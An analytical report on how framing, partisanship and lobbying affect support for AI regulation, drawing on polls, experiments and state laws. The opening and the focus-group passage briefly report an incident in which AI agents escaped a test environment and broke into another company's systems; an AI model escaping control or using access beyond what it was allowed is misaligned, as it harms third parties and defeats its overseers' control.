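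Evidence about attention to specific rules is much thinner. The most useful comes from focus groups that the research firm Engagious held in July and August 2026, partly to test a message about a recent event in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), most participants had never heard of the event. Focus groups are small and don't represent the electorate. But if people hadn't heard of one of the year's most dramatic AI incidents several weeks after it became public, few of them were likely to be following the reporting threshold in an AI rule.

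An AI rule can therefore pass almost unnoticed, whether or not its supporters describe it in technical terms, even in a year when AI helps decide elections.

### Eight ways to ask about oversight

The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours AI regulation, tested whether support depends on how the question is asked. In June 2026, it surveyed 1,007 likely voters from online panels and asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Five made people choose between two approaches, and three asked whether they supported a single proposal.

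| What voters considered | Format | For oversight | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | Choice | 78% | 8% |
| A focus on safety review, or on AI opportunity | Choice | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, like that for new drugs, or a light touch | Choice | 68% | 20% |
| Required review, or voluntary review | Choice | 65% | 22% |
| Government-led standards, or company-led standards | Choice | 62% | 24% |
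| Mandatory safety testing before release | Single proposal | 71% | 13% |
| A formal review process before release | Single proposal | 65% | 19% |
| Federal national-security testing | Single proposal | 59% | 23% |

Support ranged from 59% to 78%, and the institute concludes that it persists whatever the framing. That is fair in the sense that support always stayed above half. But the 19-point range doesn't measure the effect of wording alone, because the policies also differed. People could reasonably reject no regulation more firmly than voluntary review, or the reverse.

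Two pairs of questions come closer to a test of wording. "Formal review" won 68% support when the question compared it with the approval of new drugs and offered a lighter alternative, and 65% as a single proposal. The poll's margin of error is 4.2 points, so the difference could easily be chance. "Safety testing" before release won 71%, six points more than a "formal review process" before release. Technical framing may have helped slightly, because testing sounds more like engineering and less like bureaucracy than a review process does. Respondents may also have thought a review process would be slower or stricter.

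The institute's wording probably helped the pro-regulation side in places. The question with the highest support told respondents that mandatory standards would address extreme risks, including the use of AI to create bioweapons, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users. The institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection, but a company that opposes regulation would surely have written its own case differently.

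A question about local data centres provides cleaner evidence, because the institute kept the wording of one option fixed: a ban on data centres in the voter's area. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose the ban. When the alternative included safety, security and transparency requirements and protections for workers, 38% did. Changing the alternative lowered support for the ban by 19 points, about three times the gap between "testing" and a "review process".

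Support also differed somewhat by party. Republicans were 11 points more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI and 9 points more likely to support national-security testing, while Democrats were 6 points more likely to prefer government-led standards. Mandatory safety testing had 72% support in both parties. Emphasising security or government may therefore affect who supports a rule more than how many people do, though these questions again asked about different policies.

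### One Californian bill, two opposite results

Wording had a far larger effect in the 2024 dispute over SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, which the governor later vetoed. The AI Policy Institute told poll respondents in California that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. In July, it reported 59% support and 20% opposition. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, told its respondents about a new state agency, heavy fines on small startups and the risk that companies would take jobs elsewhere. The Chamber reported 28% support and 46% opposition.

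The 31-point difference in support shows how little most respondents knew about the bill. For many, the question was probably their only information, and each sponsor left out what the other side considered most important. The institute's question didn't mention costs. The Chamber's question gave only the arguments against the bill, and its reference to small startups was misleading because the bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train.

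The Chamber's version is close to ideological framing, since it presented the bill as an expansion of state bureaucracy. But it also included factual claims about what the bill would do. Someone who opposed SB 1047 after reading the Chamber's version may have been reacting to the bureaucracy, the fines or the lost jobs. The dispute therefore shows that opponents can make a testing bill sound unpopular, but not that ideological language alone is enough.

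In a real campaign, people hear from both sides or from neither. The Program for Public Consultation simulated the first situation by giving 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal. Experts from both sides had checked the material for balance. Between 59% and 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favour convincing. In the end, 79% supported a government test. People evidently accepted that regulation has drawbacks and wanted it anyway, which suggests that the Chamber's arguments would have reduced support less if people had also seen a reply.

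### What moves people when the wording stays plain

If wording matters less once people hear both sides, the features of the rule may matter more. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, examined this with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which respondents choose between invented proposals whose features vary at random. Researchers can use these choices to estimate how much each feature raises or lowers support.

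In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States compared pairs of AI rules. Each of the eight possible rules aimed at either innovation or safety, relied on either government or technology firms, and operated either nationally or internationally. Respondents judged the rules for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare, after reading a balanced account of the benefits and risks in each area.

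Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12 percentage points. They had to choose one proposal from each pair, so they chose a safety rule about 56% of the time and an innovation rule about 44%. Their preferences for government over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large. Respondents rated even the less popular features above the midpoint of the scale.

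Technical framing is supposed to help partly by keeping the size of government out of the discussion. If a rule's purpose matters to people about four times as much as who runs it, hiding the government's role gains the rule's supporters very little, at least with the public. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that left-right ideology did not affect which rule designs people preferred or whether they supported regulating AI at all. The respondents who preferred safety most strongly were those who saw AI as risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally.

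There are exceptions. Respondents had no clear preference between regulation by government and by firms in the workplace, Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by firms, and the preference for safety in China was not statistically significant. More importantly, the experiment varied what the rules did, not how they were described, so respondents did not hear a party leader call a safety rule socialist, for example. Ideology may have had no effect because politicians had not yet told people which side to take.

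Engagious did vary the message, though much less rigorously. It ran two rounds of "dial tests" with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who registered their reactions continuously as they listened. The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, about catastrophic AI risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script described the Hugging Face break-in instead, and participants stopped dismissing the future risks as implausible.

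Conservatives in both rounds were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" as a concept, because they mistrusted bureaucracy. The measures included federal tests of AI systems, duties to report incidents, and a switch to turn AI off in a crisis. This fits the case for technical framing, since it may help to name the test and leave out the philosophy. But the scripts also included a lot of morally charged material about jobs, children and dehumanisation, and Engagious recommends combining such material with specific measures for both sides.

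These results are suggestive at most. The published summary doesn't name a client or give the number of participants. Engagious also changed other parts of the script between rounds, so the Hugging Face story may not be the only cause of the results. Its researchers also wrote the opposing "techno-optimistic" script, which participants found weak.

### Tests, agencies and permission to release

Polls offer only limited evidence that the public accepts testing more readily than licensing, as supporters of AI rules often assume. This is partly because pollsters' categories don't match the legal ones. The Program for Public Consultation asked about requiring AI systems to "pass a government test before they can be put into use". In legal terms that is a licensing rule, yet 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported it.

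It covered AI that makes decisions in areas such as hiring and health care, and people may think differently about general-purpose models. Support was somewhat lower when the AI Policy Institute asked about the most advanced models, with 71% backing mandatory testing and 68% backing formal review "like new drugs", even though drug regulators sometimes refuse approval. Respondents also agreed, by 82% to 8%, that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. The 82% is probably inflated, because people tend to agree readily with agree-or-disagree questions that mention no drawbacks.

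People are less keen on strict AI rules when a question also offers milder ones. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but the same kind of ban lost to mandatory standards by 66% to 21%. Opponents of a strict licensing law could use this by proposing a weaker testing law, which most voters would probably accept.

Who tests AI systems seems to matter more to the public than how strict the tests are. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall describe a survey that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on keeping the United States ahead of its rivals in technology. Respondents could evidently choose more than one tester, and 72% of Americans said independent experts should test AI systems before release, compared with 48% who said the government should and 37% who said each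 company should.

Supporters of a rule could respond by describing government tests as the work of experts or by hiring independent laboratories. The second option changes what the rule does, and it would still work if an opponent ran an advertisement about federal bureaucrats.

The evidence on a new agency is weaker. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows* reports that voters in battleground areas overwhelmingly favoured both a federal AI agency and a government-designed safety test, so it doesn't show which had more support. The AI Policy Institute found that 67% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans would authorise the federal AI testing office, slightly fewer than supported mandatory testing itself.

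Sponsors' interests complicate all these comparisons. The AI Policy Institute wants regulation, and the Special Competitive Studies Project wants American technology to win, yet both found large majorities for safety rules. In the Gallup survey, 80% wanted to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. Bias is a less convincing explanation when sponsors with different aims get similar answers. The SB 1047 polls are an example of a sponsor setting out to get the opposite answer.

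Mandatory tests, official review and a federal office to carry them out all have majority support. The differences in support between them are mostly smaller than the shifts that changing the question can produce. If licensing proposals fail in legislatures, widespread public dislike of licensing is probably not the main reason.

### Legislators respond to stories and facts alike

Public opinion matters only indirectly for a bill that few people know about. Legislators and their staff will decide what happens to it, and advocates often assume that these readers are most impressed by facts and technical expertise. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested this assumption by emailing more than 7,300 US state legislative offices.

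Schiff and Schiff ran the experiment in late 2021 with a non-partisan AI think tank, which was inviting legislators to a webinar on AI policy. Each office received one of six emails at random. The email contained a story, expert information with a fact sheet, or, as a control, background about the think tank. It also framed AI as a matter of either economic and international competition or ethics and social effects. One story was about Robert Williams, whom police had wrongly arrested because of faulty facial recognition. The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the material, clicked to register for the webinar or attended it.

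Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, in relative terms. If 100 of every 1,000 offices had engaged with the control email, about 128 would have engaged with the expert version and 134 with the story. Schiff and Schiff conclude that the two approaches were equally effective. The ethical and competitive frames also did equally well, regardless of the legislators' party.

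This is the strongest study of wording discussed so far, because it assigned the emails at random and measured what real offices did. It provides no evidence that legislators need technical language to take AI seriously, or that an ethical frame puts Republicans off.

But clicking on a link does not show that an office would support a bill, since it may have clicked because the email alarmed it. The emails came from a neutral organisation that did not ask for a new law, and opponents had no chance to respond. They were sent in 2021, long before data centres became a campaign issue, and offices in states that had not yet legislated on AI were more likely to engage. Legislators who now hear about AI every week might be less curious and more partisan.

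### Support is cheap and opposition is not

None of these studies shows whether a frame makes an opponent organise. Polls measure how many people object to a proposal, but not how strongly they object or what they would do about it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 13% opposed mandatory testing and 19% opposed a formal review process. If the 13% included every large developer, and the extra 6% were people who would take no action, the rule would face the same organised opposition under either name.

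Voter surveys are also a poor way to study most of that opposition, because a sample of 1,000 people will usually include nobody who decides whether a chip maker or a trade association lobbies against a bill.

Battiston and colleagues come closer to measuring mobilisation, because they recorded whether survey respondents signed real petitions as well as what they said. Schiff and Schiff also measured behaviour, by tracking whether legislative offices attended a webinar. But the petition signers were individual citizens rather than organised groups, and the legislative offices were targets of lobbying.

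Researchers could test the missing step more directly by sending trade associations the same bill with one of two summaries, one about measurement standards and the other about restraining powerful companies. They could then record which associations submitted comments or joined a campaign. But there are few such associations, and they talk to each other. With 20 associations in each group, if 10 joined the campaign in one group and 14 in the other, the difference could easily be due to chance. A single shared email could also tell both groups about both summaries.

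## What turns an AI rule into a party dispute?

Party conflict is easier to study than organised opposition, because legislators vote and argue in public. Jacobson and colleagues combined the records of five early state AI laws with a survey of legislators to find out why only some AI bills won votes from both parties. Their results give some support to the idea that technical framing helps, but the bills that won those votes usually also required less.

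### Four possible triggers

A partisan trigger is a feature of a proposal that divides legislators along party lines. Jacobson and colleagues look for triggers in four places.

- **Problem definition.** A bill on hiring software might address the fact that applicants don't know software is judging them, or it might address racial discrimination. The parties already have opposing positions on racial justice, so the discrimination version tells legislators which side to take.
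- **Policy tool.** A duty to notify people asks little of the state, while a new regulator, or a duty to send data to an existing one, enlarges its role, which Republicans are more likely to oppose.
- **Stakeholders.** Legislators notice who testifies. Civil rights groups on one side and trade associations on the other make a bill look like a familiar party fight, while academics have some credibility with both parties.
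- **Policy area.** Software that helps judges to set bail could belong to criminal justice, where the parties have long disagreed, or to the government's use of technology, where they mostly have not.

AI is new and touches many subjects, so a bill's sponsor has some choice of policy area. Jacobson and colleagues call making this choice "subsystem shopping". It differs from venue shopping, an older term for choosing the most favourable institution, such as a court instead of a legislature. The sponsor can stay in the same legislature and present a bill about police technology as one about schools and privacy. She may need to change the witnesses and the bill's contents to make that convincing, so subsystem shopping involves more than technical framing.

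### What 129 legislative offices said

In December 2021, Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators, and nobody from California or Texas took part. Offices already interested in AI were probably more likely to answer.

The parties mostly agreed that AI needed attention. Overall, 65% wanted to start regulating immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. They disagreed more about what the government should do and about some uses of AI.

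| View | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% |
| Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labour | 30% | 18% |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

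The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. With groups this small, chance could produce a gap of up to about 18 points when opinion is evenly divided. The gaps on policing, weapons and formal regulation are therefore probably real, but the gap on labour may not be. The findings of agreement are also weaker, because a sample this small could easily miss a true difference of ten points.

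Framing an AI rule as technical may not keep it out of party disputes. Republican legislators were about 31 points less likely than Democratic legislators to support increasing the government's capacity and expertise in AI, one of the proposals that divided them most. An office that tests AI models needs experts, so even a rule about measurement can involve increasing that expertise.

Technical witnesses may be less divisive than technical agencies. Republicans thought it was much more important than Democrats did to listen to private companies, but both parties, on average, ranked academics second among seven groups on ethical and social questions.

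### What the sponsors gave up

The case studies cover laws from Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. In 2019, Greg Chaney, a Republican representative in Idaho, sponsored a bill on pretrial risk assessment tools, which estimate how likely a defendant is to offend again. According to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, the bill at first required any such tool to be "free of bias".

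That requirement met several objections. One representative disputed that the tools took race or nationality into account. An association of defence lawyers called the bill a solution in search of a problem, because the tools might help replace a cash bail system that the association considered unfair. Others doubted that anyone could show that a tool was free of bias.

Chaney then emphasised that nobody could see how the tools weighed each factor. His amendment, published as the Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), replaced the bill's text with a requirement that all such tools "shall be transparent". The law opened the records behind each tool to public inspection and testing, and gave defendants the right to see how a tool had calculated their scores. LegiScan's *ID H0118* (2019) lists no votes against the bill in the Senate or in the final House vote.

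Chaney gave up the ban on biased tools, but he told MuckRock that he still hoped watchdogs would use the records to expose bias. Groups with different aims could also support the same bill. The ACLU of Idaho's *HB 118 AA Pretrial Risk Assessment Algorithm* (2019) presents it as a restriction on tools that maintain racial bias, while Haunschild's *House Bill 118* (2019), written for the Idaho Freedom Foundation, rates it favourably because it would make government more transparent.

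The American Bail Coalition, a trade body for companies that insure bail bonds, also supported the bill and helped to draft and amend it. Those companies lose business when judges release defendants without bail, which the tools might encourage. In Jacobson and colleagues' terms, they were a disrupted industry, an established business that wants regulation because AI threatens its income. Their support could explain some of the Republican votes, regardless of how Chaney described the bill.

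Illinois began with a mild law on AI in job interviews. According to LegiScan's *Roll Call*, the 2019 bill required employers that used AI to analyse applicants' videos to tell the applicants, explain how the software worked and obtain their written consent. The bill passed with support from both parties, and its supporters in one House committee included the Chamber of Commerce. Mary Flowers, a Democratic representative, worried that notice alone would help employers justify using AI without preventing discrimination.

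Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race and ethnicity of the people they interviewed, rejected and hired. It passed the House by 112 votes to 5 and the Senate by 43 to 11 (Illinois General Assembly, *Bill Status of HB 53*, 2021). A small group of Republicans voted against it, but Representative Wheeler, also a Republican, defended it, pointing out that it involved no application, fee or certification.

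The amendment applied only to employers that relied "solely" on AI to decide whom to interview in person. The Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity (2023) told legislators that it had received no data, and it later reported the same for the year to November 2024. The state therefore learned nothing about bias from this reporting. Perhaps no employer relied solely on AI, or some did and failed to report.

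Colorado's 2021 insurance law forbids insurers to use outside data or algorithms in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other characteristics, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021). All 25 sponsors were Democrats, according to LegiScan's *CO SB169* (2021). Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed the bill or asked for radical changes. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified.

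The act exempted title insurance and some commercial policies, treated insurers' submissions as trade secrets, and gave insurers time to correct discrimination. These were real concessions, but almost no Republicans voted for the act. Jacobson and colleagues call the result a party-line vote, though at least one Republican must have supported the bill when it first passed the Senate, because the vote was 21 to 14 and Democrats held only 20 of the 35 seats.

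In 2022, Colorado passed a bill regulating facial recognition, and some of the loudest opponents of the insurance bill voted for it. The sponsors combined rules for police with rules for schools, which kept the debate from becoming purely about criminal justice. Six academics supported the restrictions. Only the Security Industry Association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with little lobbying experience, testified against them.

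The sponsors did compromise on schools. The introduced version, Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning the Use of Personal Identifying Data*, would have temporarily stopped public schools from using facial recognition. As enacted, the law only stopped them from signing new contracts until July 2025 (Colorado General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Facial Recognition* (2022)). Jacobson and colleagues say it also paused police purchases, but the official summary doesn't mention this, though it lists strict limits on police use, including a requirement for a warrant or similar justification for ongoing surveillance.

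| Law | Main requirement | What it gave up or left out | Final votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho 2019, bail tools | Open records | Proof that tools are unbiased | 60–0, 33–0 |
| Illinois 2019, video interviews | Notice, explanation and consent | Any check for discrimination | Support from both parties |
| Illinois 2021, video interviews | Data on race and ethnicity | Enforcement, and employers that don't rely solely on AI | 112–5, 43–11 |
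| Colorado 2021, insurance | Tests for unfair discrimination | Some kinds of insurance, public access to insurers' files | 41–23, 19–13 |
| Colorado 2022, facial recognition | Reports, tests, human review and limits on police | The pause on schools' existing use | 53–12, 28–7 |

The House vote comes first in each pair.

### Did the wording make the difference?

Jacobson and colleagues conclude that legislators of both parties can agree when a bill treats AI as a new problem, such as software that nobody can inspect, but divide when it treats AI as part of an old dispute about race. The Idaho bill fits this account well, although Chaney changed its content along with its message. Once he dropped the bias test, the law no longer risked keeping tools out of Idaho's courts, so some opponents had less reason to object however he described it.

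The facial recognition law fits less well. Witnesses discussed racial bias, and the law imposed demanding rules, yet at least 12 of the 24 House Republicans must have voted for the final version. Perhaps Republicans were responding to whom the law restricted. The Idaho law and the facial recognition law both restricted government, which many Republicans want to do anyway, whereas the insurance law restricted private companies. A Republican can consistently oppose both interference with insurers and police surveillance, however the laws are worded.

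The study also includes only enacted laws. States considered about 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022 and enacted 19, most of which set up studies or encouraged AI. Suppose 4 of 40 transparency bills and 2 of 10 discrimination bills had passed. There would be twice as many transparency laws, even though discrimination bills had passed at twice the rate. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot see the bills that party conflict stopped.

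Studying enacted laws also limits which party-line cases the study can include. A bill that only Democrats support can normally become law only where Democrats control the state government, as they did in Colorado. In a divided state, the insurance bill might have failed, leaving the study with no party-line case.

Research on AI legislation across the states gives mixed evidence about the role of party. According to Jacobson and colleagues' summary of a study by Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, individual legislators' party and ideology played a growing role, but one party's control of the whole state government did not explain which states adopted AI laws. Grossmann notes in *Making AI policy, are we falling behind or rushing in?* that the study also found that party alignments help to explain where consumer protection measures appear. This is consistent with the idea that a bill's subject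 matters, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the bill's wording.

The cases also give little reason to think that bipartisan laws last longer or do more. Colorado's insurance regulator issued its first rule under the 2021 act in 2023, for life insurers. Debevoise's *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the regulator extended the rule's governance and reporting duties to car and health insurers, starting in October 2025 (Colorado Division of Insurance, 2025). The most partisan of the five laws was therefore applied more widely, while the Illinois reporting law, which had much wider support, produced no data. However, the insurance law has not been tested under a Republican government.

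Jacobson and colleagues suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may accept a weak rule as a first step, while Republicans accept it because it approves the use of AI and prevents a stronger one. If so, conflict would return as soon as someone proposed a stronger rule, as it began to do in Illinois.

### Biden's executive order

The next change of president tested Executive Order 14110, which had both technical and ideological parts. President Biden signed it in October 2023. The order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence, to require companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and share the results of safety tests. Its section on equity and civil rights directed agencies to prevent algorithms from discriminating in areas such as housing and public benefits.

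President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He cancelled many other Biden orders at the same time, giving the general reason that the previous administration had adopted "deeply unpopular, inflationary, illegal, and radical practices". Three days later, Executive Order 14179 gave reasons specific to AI. It said that existing policies "act as barriers to American AI innovation" and that AI systems should be "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The 2024 Republican platform had made both complaints in one sentence, promising to repeal an order that "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas".

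Removing the equity section would have addressed only the complaint about ideology. The reporting duty still burdened companies, and its legal basis, the Defense Production Act, also drew opposition. In March 2024, a Republican-controlled House subcommittee held a hearing entitled "White House Overreach on AI", where the use of the Act was a main subject. In the state study's terms, the policy tool was a trigger, even though the reporting rule consisted largely of a numerical threshold and a form.

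The new administration kept some of the technical work but rejected Biden's language about equity. The government's AI Safety Institute continued under a new name. In April 2025, the White House budget office replaced Biden's guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI, but the new guidance still required agencies to test high-impact systems before use. The duty on private developers disappeared, and the duties that survived mostly applied to government, like Idaho's law on bail tools and Colorado's law on facial recognition.

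A purely technical version of the order would probably have lost its reporting duty as well, because Trump had campaigned against the order as a whole and revoked it along with dozens of unrelated ones. This fits Frances Lee's account of Congress, in which a president's ownership of a policy gives the other party a reason to oppose it. The legal form also made revocation easy, since a president can issue or cancel an executive order without the other party's votes. A statute with the same content would have been harder to pass but also harder to repeal.

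### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Colorado's next AI law failed without a change of governing party. In May 2024, Jared Polis, the Democratic governor, signed the Colorado AI Act, a broad law covering "high-risk" AI systems, which help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. It aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination, and required the systems' developers and users to take care to avoid it, manage risks and assess impacts.

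Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the act and soon formed a group to revise the act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that legislators later postponed its effective date from February to 30 June 2026.

Before that date, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. The state attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and a federal court ordered him not to act on violations that occurred before its ruling on xAI's request for an injunction or within 14 days after it. The Trump administration also singled out Colorado in its December 2025 order against state AI laws, claiming that a ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results".

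On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law drops the duties to manage risks and assess impacts, and DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that it also removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

The remaining requirements are mainly about transparency. Companies must tell people when an automated system materially influences an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, they must explain the system's role within 30 days. People can also correct wrong data and, where "commercially reasonable", ask for human review. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation first.

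Colorado's replacement for its 2024 act passed both chambers with what Davis Wright Tremaine calls an overwhelming majority, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support. Colorado made the same exchange as Idaho on a larger scale, giving up a duty concerning bias and keeping a right to information. The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, but the court's order also covers any law that replaces the 2024 act, so xAI's lawsuit could delay the new law or at least its enforcement.

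Party conflict explains little of the revision. Democrats controlled the legislature throughout, a Democratic governor asked for changes, and the Senate's Democratic majority leader, Robert Rodriguez, sponsored the replacement. Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the revision to extensive pressure from industry, the lawsuit, and complaints that the act was too complex and burdensome. Framing the act around discrimination may have drawn the White House's attention, but the cost of compliance was reason enough for companies to object.

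The 2021 insurance law and the 2024 act both concerned discrimination, and both came from Democrats in the same state. But the insurance law applied to one industry that already had a regulator, and officials worked out the details in stages after consulting insurers. The 2024 act covered many industries at once. This compares only two laws, but it suggests that a rule's breadth can matter more to its survival than whether its supporters talk about discrimination. SB 26-189 even treats insurers subject to the 2021 law as generally complying with the new one.

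### A Republican bill that the White House opposed

Utah's HB 286, the Artificial Intelligence Transparency Act, avoided most of the triggers in the state study. Doug Fiefia, a Republican representative who had worked at Google, introduced it in 2026. The bill would have required frontier developers to publish plans for managing severe risks and protecting children, and would have protected employees who reported dangers. It did not create a licence or address racial discrimination, and Republicans held large majorities in both chambers.

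In February, the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The legislature adjourned in March without passing it. The letter may not have been the only reason, since many bills fail at the end of a short session, but it gave Republican legislators a strong motive not to pass this one.

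Both sides of the dispute were Republicans, so a theory about differences between Democrats and Republicans cannot explain it. One side wanted the state to protect families from powerful companies, and the other wanted to keep states from regulating AI developers while Washington settled a national policy. The administration's December 2025 order still said that the national framework it wanted from Congress should make exceptions for state laws on child safety and on state governments' own use of AI. Idaho's and Colorado's rules for public agencies would probably fall within the second exception, but most of Fiefia's bill concerned private developers.

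Many state Republicans still want to regulate AI. WBHM's *These major issues have brought together Democrats and Republicans in states* reports that legislators in most states wanted to do so in 2026, and quotes the political scientist David Primo, who says big technology companies have "scrambled the typical ideological alignments". A bill can therefore attract both parties in a state capitol and still divide one of them nationally. Technical framing might have helped Fiefia win over his colleagues, but it could not resolve the disagreement with the White House about whether Utah should regulate these companies at all.

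## Who organises against AI rules, and does technical framing deter them?

Companies, trade bodies and campaign groups do most of the organised work against AI rules. They have different things to lose, and some companies want stricter rules. The White House also opposed Utah's bill, which then failed.

### What each group stands to lose

| Group | What strict AI rules could cost it |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Meta | Delayed releases, compliance costs and legal liability |
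| Investors, such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | The value of their stakes in AI companies |
| Chip makers, such as Nvidia | Foreign sales that export controls forbid |
| Trade bodies, such as the Business Software Alliance | Their members' profits, and so their members' support |
| Open-source advocates | The freedom to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model |
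| Free-market groups | The principle that people can try new technology without asking first |

Most of these stakes are inferences from how each group earns its money or what it believes. They can also conflict, as when a developer that wants to stay ahead of Chinese rivals welcomes export controls that may reduce Nvidia's sales. Anthropic is a frontier developer too, but according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026), it has pressed for stronger regulation and opposed preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject.

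Experts disagree about why a company would ask for rules. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed specialists in AI policy for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* and heard several explanations. One interviewee thought some companies sincerely put public safety first. A former congressional staffer suspected that large companies want the law to require what they already do, so that their competitors have to pay for it as well.

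Trade bodies are more uniformly hostile to AI rules. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that trade bodies generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. Large companies may have more say over a trade body's position, and officials may mistake that position for an industry consensus. A company can therefore support a rule in public while its trade body lobbies against the rule.

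### The industry's case

The industry's best-known complaint is that state laws are fragmented. A developer usually releases the same model nationwide, so it has to satisfy every state's definitions, deadlines and forms. If 20 states passed AI laws and each cost a company $200,000 a year in legal work, the $4 million annual total would be trivial for OpenAI but could bankrupt a start-up with $10 million in the bank. Laws meant to restrain the largest companies could therefore protect them from smaller competitors, which is why the industry wants a single national standard.

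Opponents also complain that legislators are acting too early. Legislators have to guess which models are dangerous and which tests would reveal it, and statutes are slow to change when a guess is wrong. Laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products already cover many of the harms. Companies have therefore urged governments to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and leave general-purpose models alone. Free-market writers use the term "permissionless innovation" for the wider principle that people should be free to try a technology until someone shows that it does harm.

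Delay can also do harm. If a model would help chemists find a drug, patients wait longer for that drug while the model is in review. Open-source advocates add that a developer who publishes a model's weights cannot control what other people do with them, so a duty to prevent all misuse would amount to a ban on publishing. They think this would be a serious loss, because open models help small firms compete and help outsiders study the technology. Companies also regularly tell policymakers that regulation would help China win an "AI arms race".

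The fragmentation argument is probably the strongest of these, because it doesn't depend on a forecast about AI. But it has less force against laws that apply only to the largest developers. An economist at a think tank told Wei and colleagues that worries about barriers to entry don't apply to training runs that cost a billion dollars. And a national standard solves the problem of fragmentation only if it contains real requirements. HR NEWS (2026) cites reporters at NOTUS, a Washington news site, who call the industry's phrase "national regulatory framework" a euphemism for blocking state laws.

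Uncertainty can also be a reason to act, because if a harm could be irreversible, waiting for proof could be the worse mistake. The argument about China supports tighter limits on chip exports as well as it supports faster American development, though chip makers want only faster development.

### What lobbying reports show

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each spent a record amount on federal lobbying between July and September 2026. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) lists $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI, a total of $5.79 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) gives a total of about $7.5 million, up 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from the year before.

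Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia using the definition of lobbying in tax law, while the other two companies used the one in the lobbying law. This makes Nvidia's figure hard to compare with the others, but it doesn't explain why POGO's total exceeds the sum of the three companies' figures. POGO may have added reports from outside lobbying firms that the companies hired.

The increase is large for AI developers, but the amounts are ordinary for big technology companies. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its spending and Anthropic nearly tripled its own, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*).

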